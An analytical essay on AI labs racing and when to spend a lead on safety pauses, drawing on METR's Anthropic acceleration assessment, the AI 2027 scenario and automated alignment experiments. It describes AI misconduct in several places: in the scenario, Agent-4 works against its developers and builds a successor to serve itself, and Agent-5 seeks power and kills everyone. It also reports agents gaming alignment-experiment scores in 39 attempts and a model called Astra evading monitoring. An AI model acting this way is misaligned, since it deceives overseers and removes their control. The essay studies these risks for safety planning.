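The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. The evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

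Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one index. METR estimates that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

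The acceleration looks smaller to anyone who can see only publicly released models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

However, the estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI is likely to progress fastest. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates were still rising.

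Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered quickly. A company also speeds up less than its individual employees do, because speeding up one part of the work doesn't speed up the whole in proportion. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

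METR's doubling refers to overall progress, so it has to be roughly converted before it can be compared with a progress multiplier. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the overall pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Assuming, as before, that half of progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, algorithmic research is running about 2.6 times as fast. This estimate is crude because the 80% is uncertain and the comparison period already included some help from AI. It puts Anthropic well below a multiplier of 10 or 50, but the effect is no longer negligible.

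Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He defends the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

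The assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company's rivals are speeding up as well. It gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether AI is a normal technology. People were still directing the research, and most of the speedup came from AI assisting them. But the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next twelve months. METR isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it learned more.

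### Progress can double without a runaway loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated in September how strong the feedback loops were. They multiplied the effects at each step of a loop, such as the effect of better AI on research output and how much that output improves AI. They concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power, though the loops seemed to be getting stronger.

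METR's finding doesn't contradict this. If each improvement in AI leads to another half as large in the next generation, one unit of progress brings another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. AI has doubled the gain, but the effect shrinks with each generation, and the company still depends on its people and chip purchases for further progress. If each improvement instead led to one slightly larger than itself, the gains would grow with every generation.

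*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines this threshold more formally, using a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will spread. In its model, the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without the loop being self-amplifying. The pace of progress alone, even if it doubled, therefore wouldn't prove whether an explosion has begun.

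Forecasters still reacted strongly to METR's report. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. These forecasts draw on the same partly redacted assessment, so they aren't independent confirmation.

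### A blurred start and a slow acceleration

People inside the companies may also struggle to tell when the critical period has begun. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR used figures from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

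METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If a company and its reviewers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed while looking at the same internal data, a developer that plans to become careful once automated research begins could easily start late.

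A slow acceleration would weaken the thesis more than an unclear starting point would. If experiments or tasks that still need humans kept the multiplier at two or three for most of a decade, a misaligned system could still pass on its faults, but people would have years to find them. The risk would be spread over those years instead of concentrated in a short period, so a month of haste in 2027 might do about as much harm as a month in 2032.

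If the acceleration were uneven, the most dangerous months would come some time after the fastest research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that improves only at AI research benchmarks from AI that improves at economically valuable work in general. If progress were mostly narrow, research could speed up sharply without producing systems able to take control of anything. In that case, Toner and colleagues expect a lag while developers collect data and adapt their systems to other fields.

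Progress could also come in bursts. Davidson noted that even if diminishing returns eventually slow research down, it might first run ten times as fast for a while. A company could speed up until it ran short of computing power, wait for new chips and then speed up again. Developers would have little time for checks during each burst, but they could use the pauses to fix what they had missed. The thesis would then apply to several short periods spread over years, and a developer that used up its lead in the first period would have none left for the next.

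## What does the race change in the AI 2027 scenario?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, describes a single sharp acceleration that leads up to one decision about whether to keep racing. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the leading company keeps racing and people lose control of AI, and one in which it slows down and they stay in control.

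### From automated coding to superintelligence in nine months

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that designs its models to be especially good at AI research, so that each one speeds up work on the next. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, which means it can do the best human engineer's coding work faster. OpenBrain can run 200,000 copies, but algorithmic research becomes only four times as fast. OpenBrain then uses this coding labour to build exercises that train Agent-3 in skills it lacks, such as choosing experiments. By June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add.

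| Month in 2027 | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier for algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March | Do all the coding in AI research | 4 |
| June | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| August | Do all the intellectual work of AI research as well as the best people | 25 |
| September | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 |
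| November | Vastly outperform them | 250 |
| December | Far outperform the best people at every intellectual task (superintelligence) | 2,000 |

The last two rows apply only if the company keeps racing. The June multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. Very high multipliers can't last long. If an approach would take human researchers five to ten years to exhaust, AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

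These dates are very uncertain. AI 2027 says the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, a year of changes would take five years, and OpenBrain could have months to make a decision that it has to make within weeks in the scenario.

### Where the rivalry with China comes in

In mid-2026 DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so its intelligence services plan to steal an American model. In February 2027 they steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. OpenBrain has improved its security by then, but not enough to stop a determined state. *AI 2027* notes that in early 2026 the company mostly blocked its security staff from introducing measures that could slow research.

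By August, the stolen model has helped DeepCent get within two months of OpenBrain, but DeepCent still works at less than half the pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no result. The White House believes it must keep developing AI or lose to China.

The rivalry also weakens oversight inside OpenBrain. The government requires security clearances for staff who work on the models, and some people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs for fear they might become whistleblowers. Of the 200 employees who know what Agent-2 can do, 140 work on making models more capable and only 10 work on alignment. OpenBrain later lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, partly because it fears Chinese infiltration. A model that nobody fully understands then controls some of the systems meant to contain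 it.

Agent-4 is misaligned mainly because OpenBrain's training methods are flawed, and they would have the same effect without a rival. Competition makes the problem worse because it makes the company's leaders reluctant to give up performance for safety and gives them a reason not to stop and investigate.

In September, several tests suggest that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but each result could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using the model and go back to Agent-3 while it investigates. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. If they had no rival, they would have little reason to refuse a few months of tests. The race gives them a reason to continue while the evidence is uncertain, although conclusive evidence would make that much harder to justify, even with DeepCent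 so close.

According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power if they slowed down. They might therefore want to continue even without competition from China, and the race gives them a respectable reason to do so.

### One vote and two endings

In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to do so. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without removing the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

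By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader, now afraid of both misalignment and losing, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. They had said a two-month lead was too small to let them slow down, but they now treat a three-month lead as a reason to keep going. A larger lead leads to more safety work only if the company wants to use the extra time that way. Agent-5 then uses the race to argue for wider powers, and it eventually kills everyone.

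In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It restricts the ability of Agent-4's copies to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling the project's alignment expertise. The researchers question the copies separately, catch them contradicting each other and gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would notice if it tried to plot against them. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 at that point. A month with Safer-1 therefore produces about 1.7 years of ordinary algorithmic progress, while a month with Agent-4 would produce nearly six. By this measure, the safety tax is about four years of ordinary progress every month.

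The President tries to protect OpenBrain's lead by effectively shutting down the AI projects of the next five American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, but OpenBrain gradually pulls ahead again because it has five times as much computing power.

Going back to a weaker model uses up the lead faster than pausing would. At the August multipliers, OpenBrain could in theory have paused for about five months before DeepCent caught up. In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead lasts only about two months after the vote, because it spends October training a less capable model than it had in September while DeepCent keeps improving its own.

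### How much of the better outcome comes from delay?

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and only about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. If OpenBrain had paused for those four months and changed nothing else, the same small team would have studied Agent-4, still unable to read its reasoning. The team might have found conclusive evidence, but in the story that takes a larger team and restrictions on how Agent-4's copies communicate. Even with that evidence, the team would have needed a safer model to replace Agent-4.

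The other changes would have been difficult without a delay. OpenBrain needed time to train Safer-1, and had to accept slower research once the model was ready. So the delay is mostly a result of the other measures, and the extra computing power helps make it possible. We can't tell from the story how much of the benefit comes from each change, but most of it seems to come from how OpenBrain uses the four months.

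Readable reasoning probably matters most. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its whole story becomes more optimistic. That would help even a company that kept racing. A developer could choose to preserve readable reasoning before the critical period began, although competition would make that choice harder if the alternative were more than three times as fast.

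The slowdown also doesn't end the race. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but slowing down would put it further behind, so it picks a quick alignment method that fails. In April 2028 some people at OpenBrain beg for more time to check its new superintelligence, Safer-4, and the company again refuses because DeepCent is close behind. By then AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that people rely on.

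The outcome is good because Safer-4 really is aligned and has enough computing power to negotiate a good deal with the misaligned Chinese system. The world also has to trust the small committee of executives and officials that controls Safer-4. The October vote gave one company enough time to fix its model, but the competitive pressure remained. If the fix had failed, the second refusal to wait could have been as disastrous as the first.

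### Product launches matter less than earlier haste

OpenBrain releases several models in response to competitors. It releases Agent-1 after rivals match its previous public model, and a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027 after other American companies launch their own models. Outside evaluators get that version only a week before release, and their early results suggest that a modified copy could help amateurs design a biological weapon. This is a serious risk of misuse, but it has little to do with how people lose control of AI. OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 and Agent-4 for internal use, and the takeover would work the same way without the July launch.

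This fits the view that how often companies release models matters much less than how they use them internally. But it is weak evidence, because AI 2027 leaves out smaller releases to keep the story short. It also doesn't work out what would have happened if OpenBrain had released fewer models and so had less money for computing power.

Haste before automated research matters much more in the scenario. OpenBrain prioritized research speed over security in 2026, China stole Agent-2 in 2027, and OpenBrain's smaller lead became an argument for continuing to use Agent-4. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, which requires earlier haste to have little effect on the critical period.

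A more careful company might have had its model stolen anyway. AI 2027 says that no American AI project is on track to be secure against theft by a hostile state by 2027. That may be right, in which case slightly better security would only have delayed the theft. But even a delay could have helped, since China would have had less time to use the stolen model before the vote.

### What a scenario can show

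A detailed story can show how a series of events might fit together and which steps it depends on, but not how likely the whole series is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thinks specific hypotheses are still worth proposing, even unlikely ones. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This should have helped them find steps that made no sense, but a tabletop exercise is limited evidence of what a real company would do.

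The two endings of AI 2027 differ in more than the vote, because the authors wrote them in different ways. For the race ending, they repeatedly asked what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branch point and asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control. They had chosen a good outcome in advance, so the difference between the endings is not an estimate of what slowing down would achieve. A third ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and still fails, might be more likely than the slowdown ending they wrote.

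The authors recommend neither ending, though they think the committee's decision to slow down is better than its decision to race. They describe the slowdown ending as muddling through with the help of luck, and say it makes optimistic technical assumptions. Their later proposal, AI 2040: Plan A, calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports.

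MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is harsher about the slowdown ending. It is a personal essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and doesn't speak for the whole organisation. The essay praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Its author doubts that political leaders would take the risk of misalignment so seriously. He also expects Agent-4 to have prepared for a possible shutdown.

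His doubts about coordination are the most relevant to the race. He expects that if one side went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who opposed the pause might take models to other countries and start new projects there. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. The slowdown ending partly avoids this problem by giving OpenBrain much more computing power than DeepCent, so OpenBrain can lose its lead and still recover, which a company without that advantage might not be able to do.

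He also raises a technical problem with Safer-1's successor. OpenBrain develops that model by trying many training methods and reading the resulting models' reasoning to see which methods work. Selecting models because their reasoning looks safe may produce models that are good at looking safe. This objection is serious because the slowdown ending relies mainly on readable reasoning. OpenBrain avoids training the reasoning itself to look nice, which helps, but choosing training methods based on that reasoning could still have a similar effect.

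### How the forecast has held up

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but they never claimed it was more likely than not. Their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. The MIRI essay argues that a story built by choosing the most plausible next step each time tends to be too fast because it leaves out wars, scandals and other surprises.

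FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast for superhuman coders, expected these to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The authors revised their forecast in July 2025, pushing the median back by a year and a half. They later found they had also drawn one of the main curves incorrectly.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but the graders trust that figure less because nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown by the incorrect curve, but was slightly ahead of a corrected curve.

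If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders shift this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes nine months to cover the same period, so a real company might have more time to resolve ambiguous evidence.

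The speedup in AI research was one of the weakest results in February. One of the graders later explained on Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a change in their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, and less from slower growth since then. Newer evidence suggests that the speedup may no longer be behind the scenario's schedule. The scenario had AI making algorithmic research about 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while the rough calculation from METR's assessment of Anthropic gives about 2.6. However, the two figures use different starting points, and the second is very uncertain.

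Even perfect benchmark predictions wouldn't establish when AI will automate research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring us to human-level AI. The grading is therefore better evidence of whether the early part of the scenario was on track than of whether the rest will follow.

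The scenario's most important error for the argument about racing may be the size of the lead. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, but in early 2026 the graders estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of the next. The MIRI essay had predicted this, because researchers change jobs, talk to each other and publish their results. The slowdown ending depends on one company being so far ahead that its committee can slow the most advanced American AI development and its weaker rivals will agree to merge with it. If several companies were nearly level, a vote at one of them would slow only that company, and the others would have much less reason to give up their computing power.

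## Is a month of delay worth more during automated research than today?

A company that is two months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for two months now or once AI does most of its research, but not both. The argument for waiting is that the later pause would accomplish more, because the company would have stronger AI systems to study and could use them for safety research. Waiting would be a mistake if AI turned out to help little with that research, if the lead shrank before the company used it, or if an accident happened first.

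### The argument for saving the lead

*Slowing AI* calls the period shortly before developers deploy the models that matter most "crunch time", and lists uses for extra time. Researchers could work on safety and strategy, governments could respond, and people in companies and governments could understand the danger better and act on it. A company could also do the extra work needed to make its model safe (the "safety tax"), but only if that model already exists.

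The best reason to wait until the critical period to pause is probably that a company could then work on the system it is actually worried about. A company that pauses today can study today's models and hope the lessons carry over to later ones.

The essay also expects other improvements by then, such as a larger safety field and more serious attention from governments. But more people would be competing for influence, and the world might be changing very quickly. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising they are in crunch time. That may be hard, since METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

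A rough draft of an alignment roadmap for the scenario *AI 2040* turns this argument into advice about timing. In its example, a careful company has a lead of one to twelve months. The company keeps making its systems more capable until they could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust them. Then it stops and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and better at safety work. It saves the rest for after the handoff, when the systems would need time to make their successors safe.

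Stopping earlier would use up some of the lead while the AI helpers were still weak. Stopping later might not help much either, because people would have to hold back smarter systems until they understood the work those systems had done.

This advice assumes that the risk before the stopping point is fairly low compared with the risk after it, as long as the company monitors and restricts its systems. Suppose a pause at the recommended point lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, and the same pause a year earlier lowers it by four (invented figures). Waiting is then better unless the extra year of development adds more than six points of risk. The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's ability to evade monitoring make it harder to be confident that the added risk would be that small.

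The roadmap makes exceptions. A company might stop earlier if its safeguards were failing, though the roadmap allows some extra risk at that stage to save time for later. A company with a large lead can pause early and still have time left.

Poor security is a less obvious exception. If a foreign rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models, it slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader can slow down early and keep almost all of its lead. This holds only if American companies slow down together and the rival makes little progress by itself. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer kept improving its stolen model and caught up after OpenBrain slowed down.

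### How much more safety work a month would buy

By Amdahl's law, the size of the advantage depends on how much of safety research AI can speed up. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, one month produces

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

months' worth of unaided safety work. The table uses invented speedups of 1.5 for today and 10 for the critical period.

| Share of safety work that AI speeds up | Output of a month today | Output of a month in the critical period | Advantage of waiting |
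|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 10.00 | 6.7 times |
| 80% | 1.36 | 3.57 | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.1 times |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

The share of the work that AI can speed up matters more than the size of the speedup. If AI can speed up half of the work, raising the speedup from 10x to 100x increases a month's output only from 1.82 to 1.98 times what it would be without the speedup.

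For work that AI can't speed up, a month is worth the same in both periods. Passing a law comes close to this, because legislators have to negotiate and vote however quickly AI can draft the text. Such work also has to start early. If a law takes two years to pass and the critical period lasts one, the law will come too late unless legislators start before that period begins.

These figures apply to a pause in which the company stops making its systems more capable. Safety research then doesn't have to keep up with new capabilities, so even a modest speedup is useful. Without a pause, the same 3.57 months' worth of safety work might come with ten or more months' worth of progress in capabilities.

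The formula also leaves out any effect of a delay today on the speed of the critical period. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AI research becomes fully automated later than 2027, progress afterwards will probably be slower. It adds that if automation took until 2045, the safety community would have about 20 more years to understand the problem and build resources. On this view, extra time today could make the later period less frantic.

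However, the reason for the delay matters. If automation comes late because AI research is hard, one would expect slower progress afterwards. If it comes late because companies paused while chip factories kept running, the compute overhang could make progress faster. According to the same essay, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead by 2045, so American companies could lose their lead over China by waiting that long.

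### How well AI does safety research now

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models, which already help develop their successors, could also speed up alignment research. A larger experiment in August partly answered this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues chose ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user).

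For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the result. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run.

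Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never been told about, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods, which covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Using the AI model costs about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for that long costs roughly $130, not counting the chips. A human researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

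This isn't a measured speedup, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The experiment shows that agents can search cheaply through many methods once people have decided what to measure. Giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't improve its results, so people may already add little to that search. But the researchers still had to choose the faults and validate the benchmarks.

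A smaller test more closely resembled the critical period, when AI systems would be aligning more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training for the released version closed 72%.

That is impressive, but the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

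The team also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent that was trying might be harder to catch.

The experiments had the advantage of being quick. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and each attempt to fix one would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

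### Some safety work may be hard to speed up

Many tasks in safety research have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such tasks "fuzzy" and argue that human judgement about many of them is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding whether a test on a small model provides evidence about a much more capable one, and combining several studies into one estimate of how safe a system is.

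Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. All three will be wrong in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but could be wrong in one case in ten if they rest on the same false assumption. A shared false assumption is more likely when copies of one AI model carry out the studies, because the copies have the same training.

This can happen even if the AI is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice. Physicists eventually learned from experiments that there was no aether carrying light waves, but alignment researchers might discover their error only by deploying a misaligned system.

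People therefore need time to understand the work before they rely on it. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, but checking that part takes people a quarter of the time they once needed to do it themselves, a month produces 2.08 months' worth of safety work instead of 3.57. If today's figure of 1.36 already includes checking, a month of delay during automated research produces only about 1.5 times as much safety work as a month of delay today.

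A company could skip the checking and get the larger number, but much of what it counted as progress might be wrong. A pause could then make things worse by giving the company enough reassuring evidence to go ahead with a system it would otherwise have distrusted.

### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what safety work might look like with different amounts of time and political support. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to prepare a quick and possibly makeshift handoff.

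Under Plan D the company as a whole is barely committed, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

Plan A and Plan E differ in much more than time, so dividing the difference in risk between them by ten years, which gives about half a percentage point per month, does not show how much a month of delay lowers the risk. Plan A also includes large investments in safety and a slow, controlled increase in capabilities. A company in Plan E that received ten extra years might spend them on better products. The step from Plan E to Plan D mainly adds a team that works on the problem, so any benefit from that step comes mostly from the team's effort.

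The plans would also be carried out in different circumstances. Governments might agree to Plan A because they had seen clear evidence of misalignment, and that evidence would also help researchers. Part of the lower risk would then come from the evidence rather than the delay. To isolate the effect of delay, one would have to change only the number of months and keep the company, its staff and its safeguards the same. The figures are also one researcher's judgement, so they are better evidence of how much he thinks commitment and time matter together than of what a month is worth.

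Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, which depend heavily on company leaders and staff. That makes sense if the longer, safer plans are unlikely to get political support.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's version of Plan A, the American-Chinese slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), developers push ahead in the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, when their systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. So even with years to spare, the plan leaves most of the safety work until AI can do it and uses the extra time then, partly because an agreement between the two countries might not last if they waited indefinitely.

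### Do the first months help most?

A company with a lead of two or three months needs to know whether a pause that short would help. One view is that the first months would help most, because the company would start with the easiest and most useful steps, such as testing a suspicious model more thoroughly or going back to an earlier one. Later months would go to harder problems with less certain results.

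The opposite view is that short delays help very little, because people are safe only once several problems have all been solved. Solving three out of four may not help much if the fourth alone is enough to cause an AI takeover. Some projects, such as developing a new method of training AI whose goals people can verify, also produce nothing until they are finished.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each problem has a 50% chance of being solved with six months of unaided safety work, a 75% chance with twelve, and so on. The company works on all of its problems at once, and solving one doesn't affect the chance of solving the others. The table compares three-month pauses, using the earlier case in which AI can speed up 80% of the work.

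| When the company pauses for three months | Equivalent unaided work | Chance of success with one problem | Chance of solving all of four problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.1 months | 38% | 2% |
| In the critical period | 10.7 months | 71% | 25% |

Waiting roughly doubles the chance of success if there is only one problem and multiplies it by more than twelve if there are four, although with four, failure is still more likely than success. So believing that short delays do little can strengthen the argument for saving the whole lead, because a short pause today would be nearly useless. It also strengthens the argument for finding more time than a single company's lead provides.

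If the first months of work help most, it may be better to split the lead between the two periods. A month of careful testing today and another during automated research might find more faults than two months of testing during automated research, since testing today would catch the easy faults in AI models that people can still fix. We can't settle this with the model above, because it assumes that the problems are the same in both periods. More capable systems may be harder to align, in which case each month of work on them would accomplish less than the table suggests.

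A more basic objection to any pause is that safety researchers learn from seeing how people use AI, so they may learn little during one. This is a good reason not to stop everything, but a company could stop making its systems generally more capable while it kept selling them and studying their mistakes. At the pace of development in *AI 2027*, continuing would also limit what researchers learn, because each new system would replace the last before they had learned much from it.

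### How much lead there is to save

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by skill. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds a similar gap using a different index. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month gap is therefore the time open models took to reach 51 after a closed model did, not the time they will take to reach 60.

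These figures are only a rough guide to the American lead over China. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, but they can keep better ones private. Public benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can prepare for them. Comparing released models also leaves out any models that the leading American companies have only internally.

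The lead over other American companies is smaller. The *AI 2027* graders put it at two months at most in early 2026, which is the bottom of the range in Greenblatt's Plan C. If AI sped up 80% of the work tenfold, a company could do about seven months' worth of unaided safety work in two months, and about 14 months' worth in four. But it could use all four months only if its American rivals slowed down too.

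A company that saves its lead for later may lose some of it while waiting. In the 80% case, waiting is 2.6 times as productive, so it is worthwhile if at least 38% of the lead survives until the critical period. In the 50% case, at least 66% has to survive. If the lead shrank by 5% a month (a rate chosen for illustration), waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 19 months in the first case and eight in the second.

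Epoch AI's two estimates show no sign that the lead over open-weight developers is shrinking, but a company's lead over its closest rivals is harder to protect. Those rivals can hire its researchers and train their own models on the outputs of its public models. A company that expects to lose most of its lead this way has a reason to use it for safety work sooner, even if it would get less done per month than it would later.

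## How does racing today change the later period?

What a company and its rivals do now will partly determine how large a lead it has when AI starts doing most of its research, as well as its security, debts, testing habits and the laws it has to follow. Haste today can do harm directly, when a company releases a model it hasn't tested properly, and indirectly, by making automated research more dangerous later. The strong form of the thesis is true only if both effects are small.

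### Testing time fell from months to days

The best-documented case of shortened testing comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they said they had only days for evaluations that normally take several months.

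OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but gave testers only days for o3, a more powerful model. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports, citing a newspaper's sources, that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. If those sources are right, OpenAI shortened testing because of racing and not just for efficiency.

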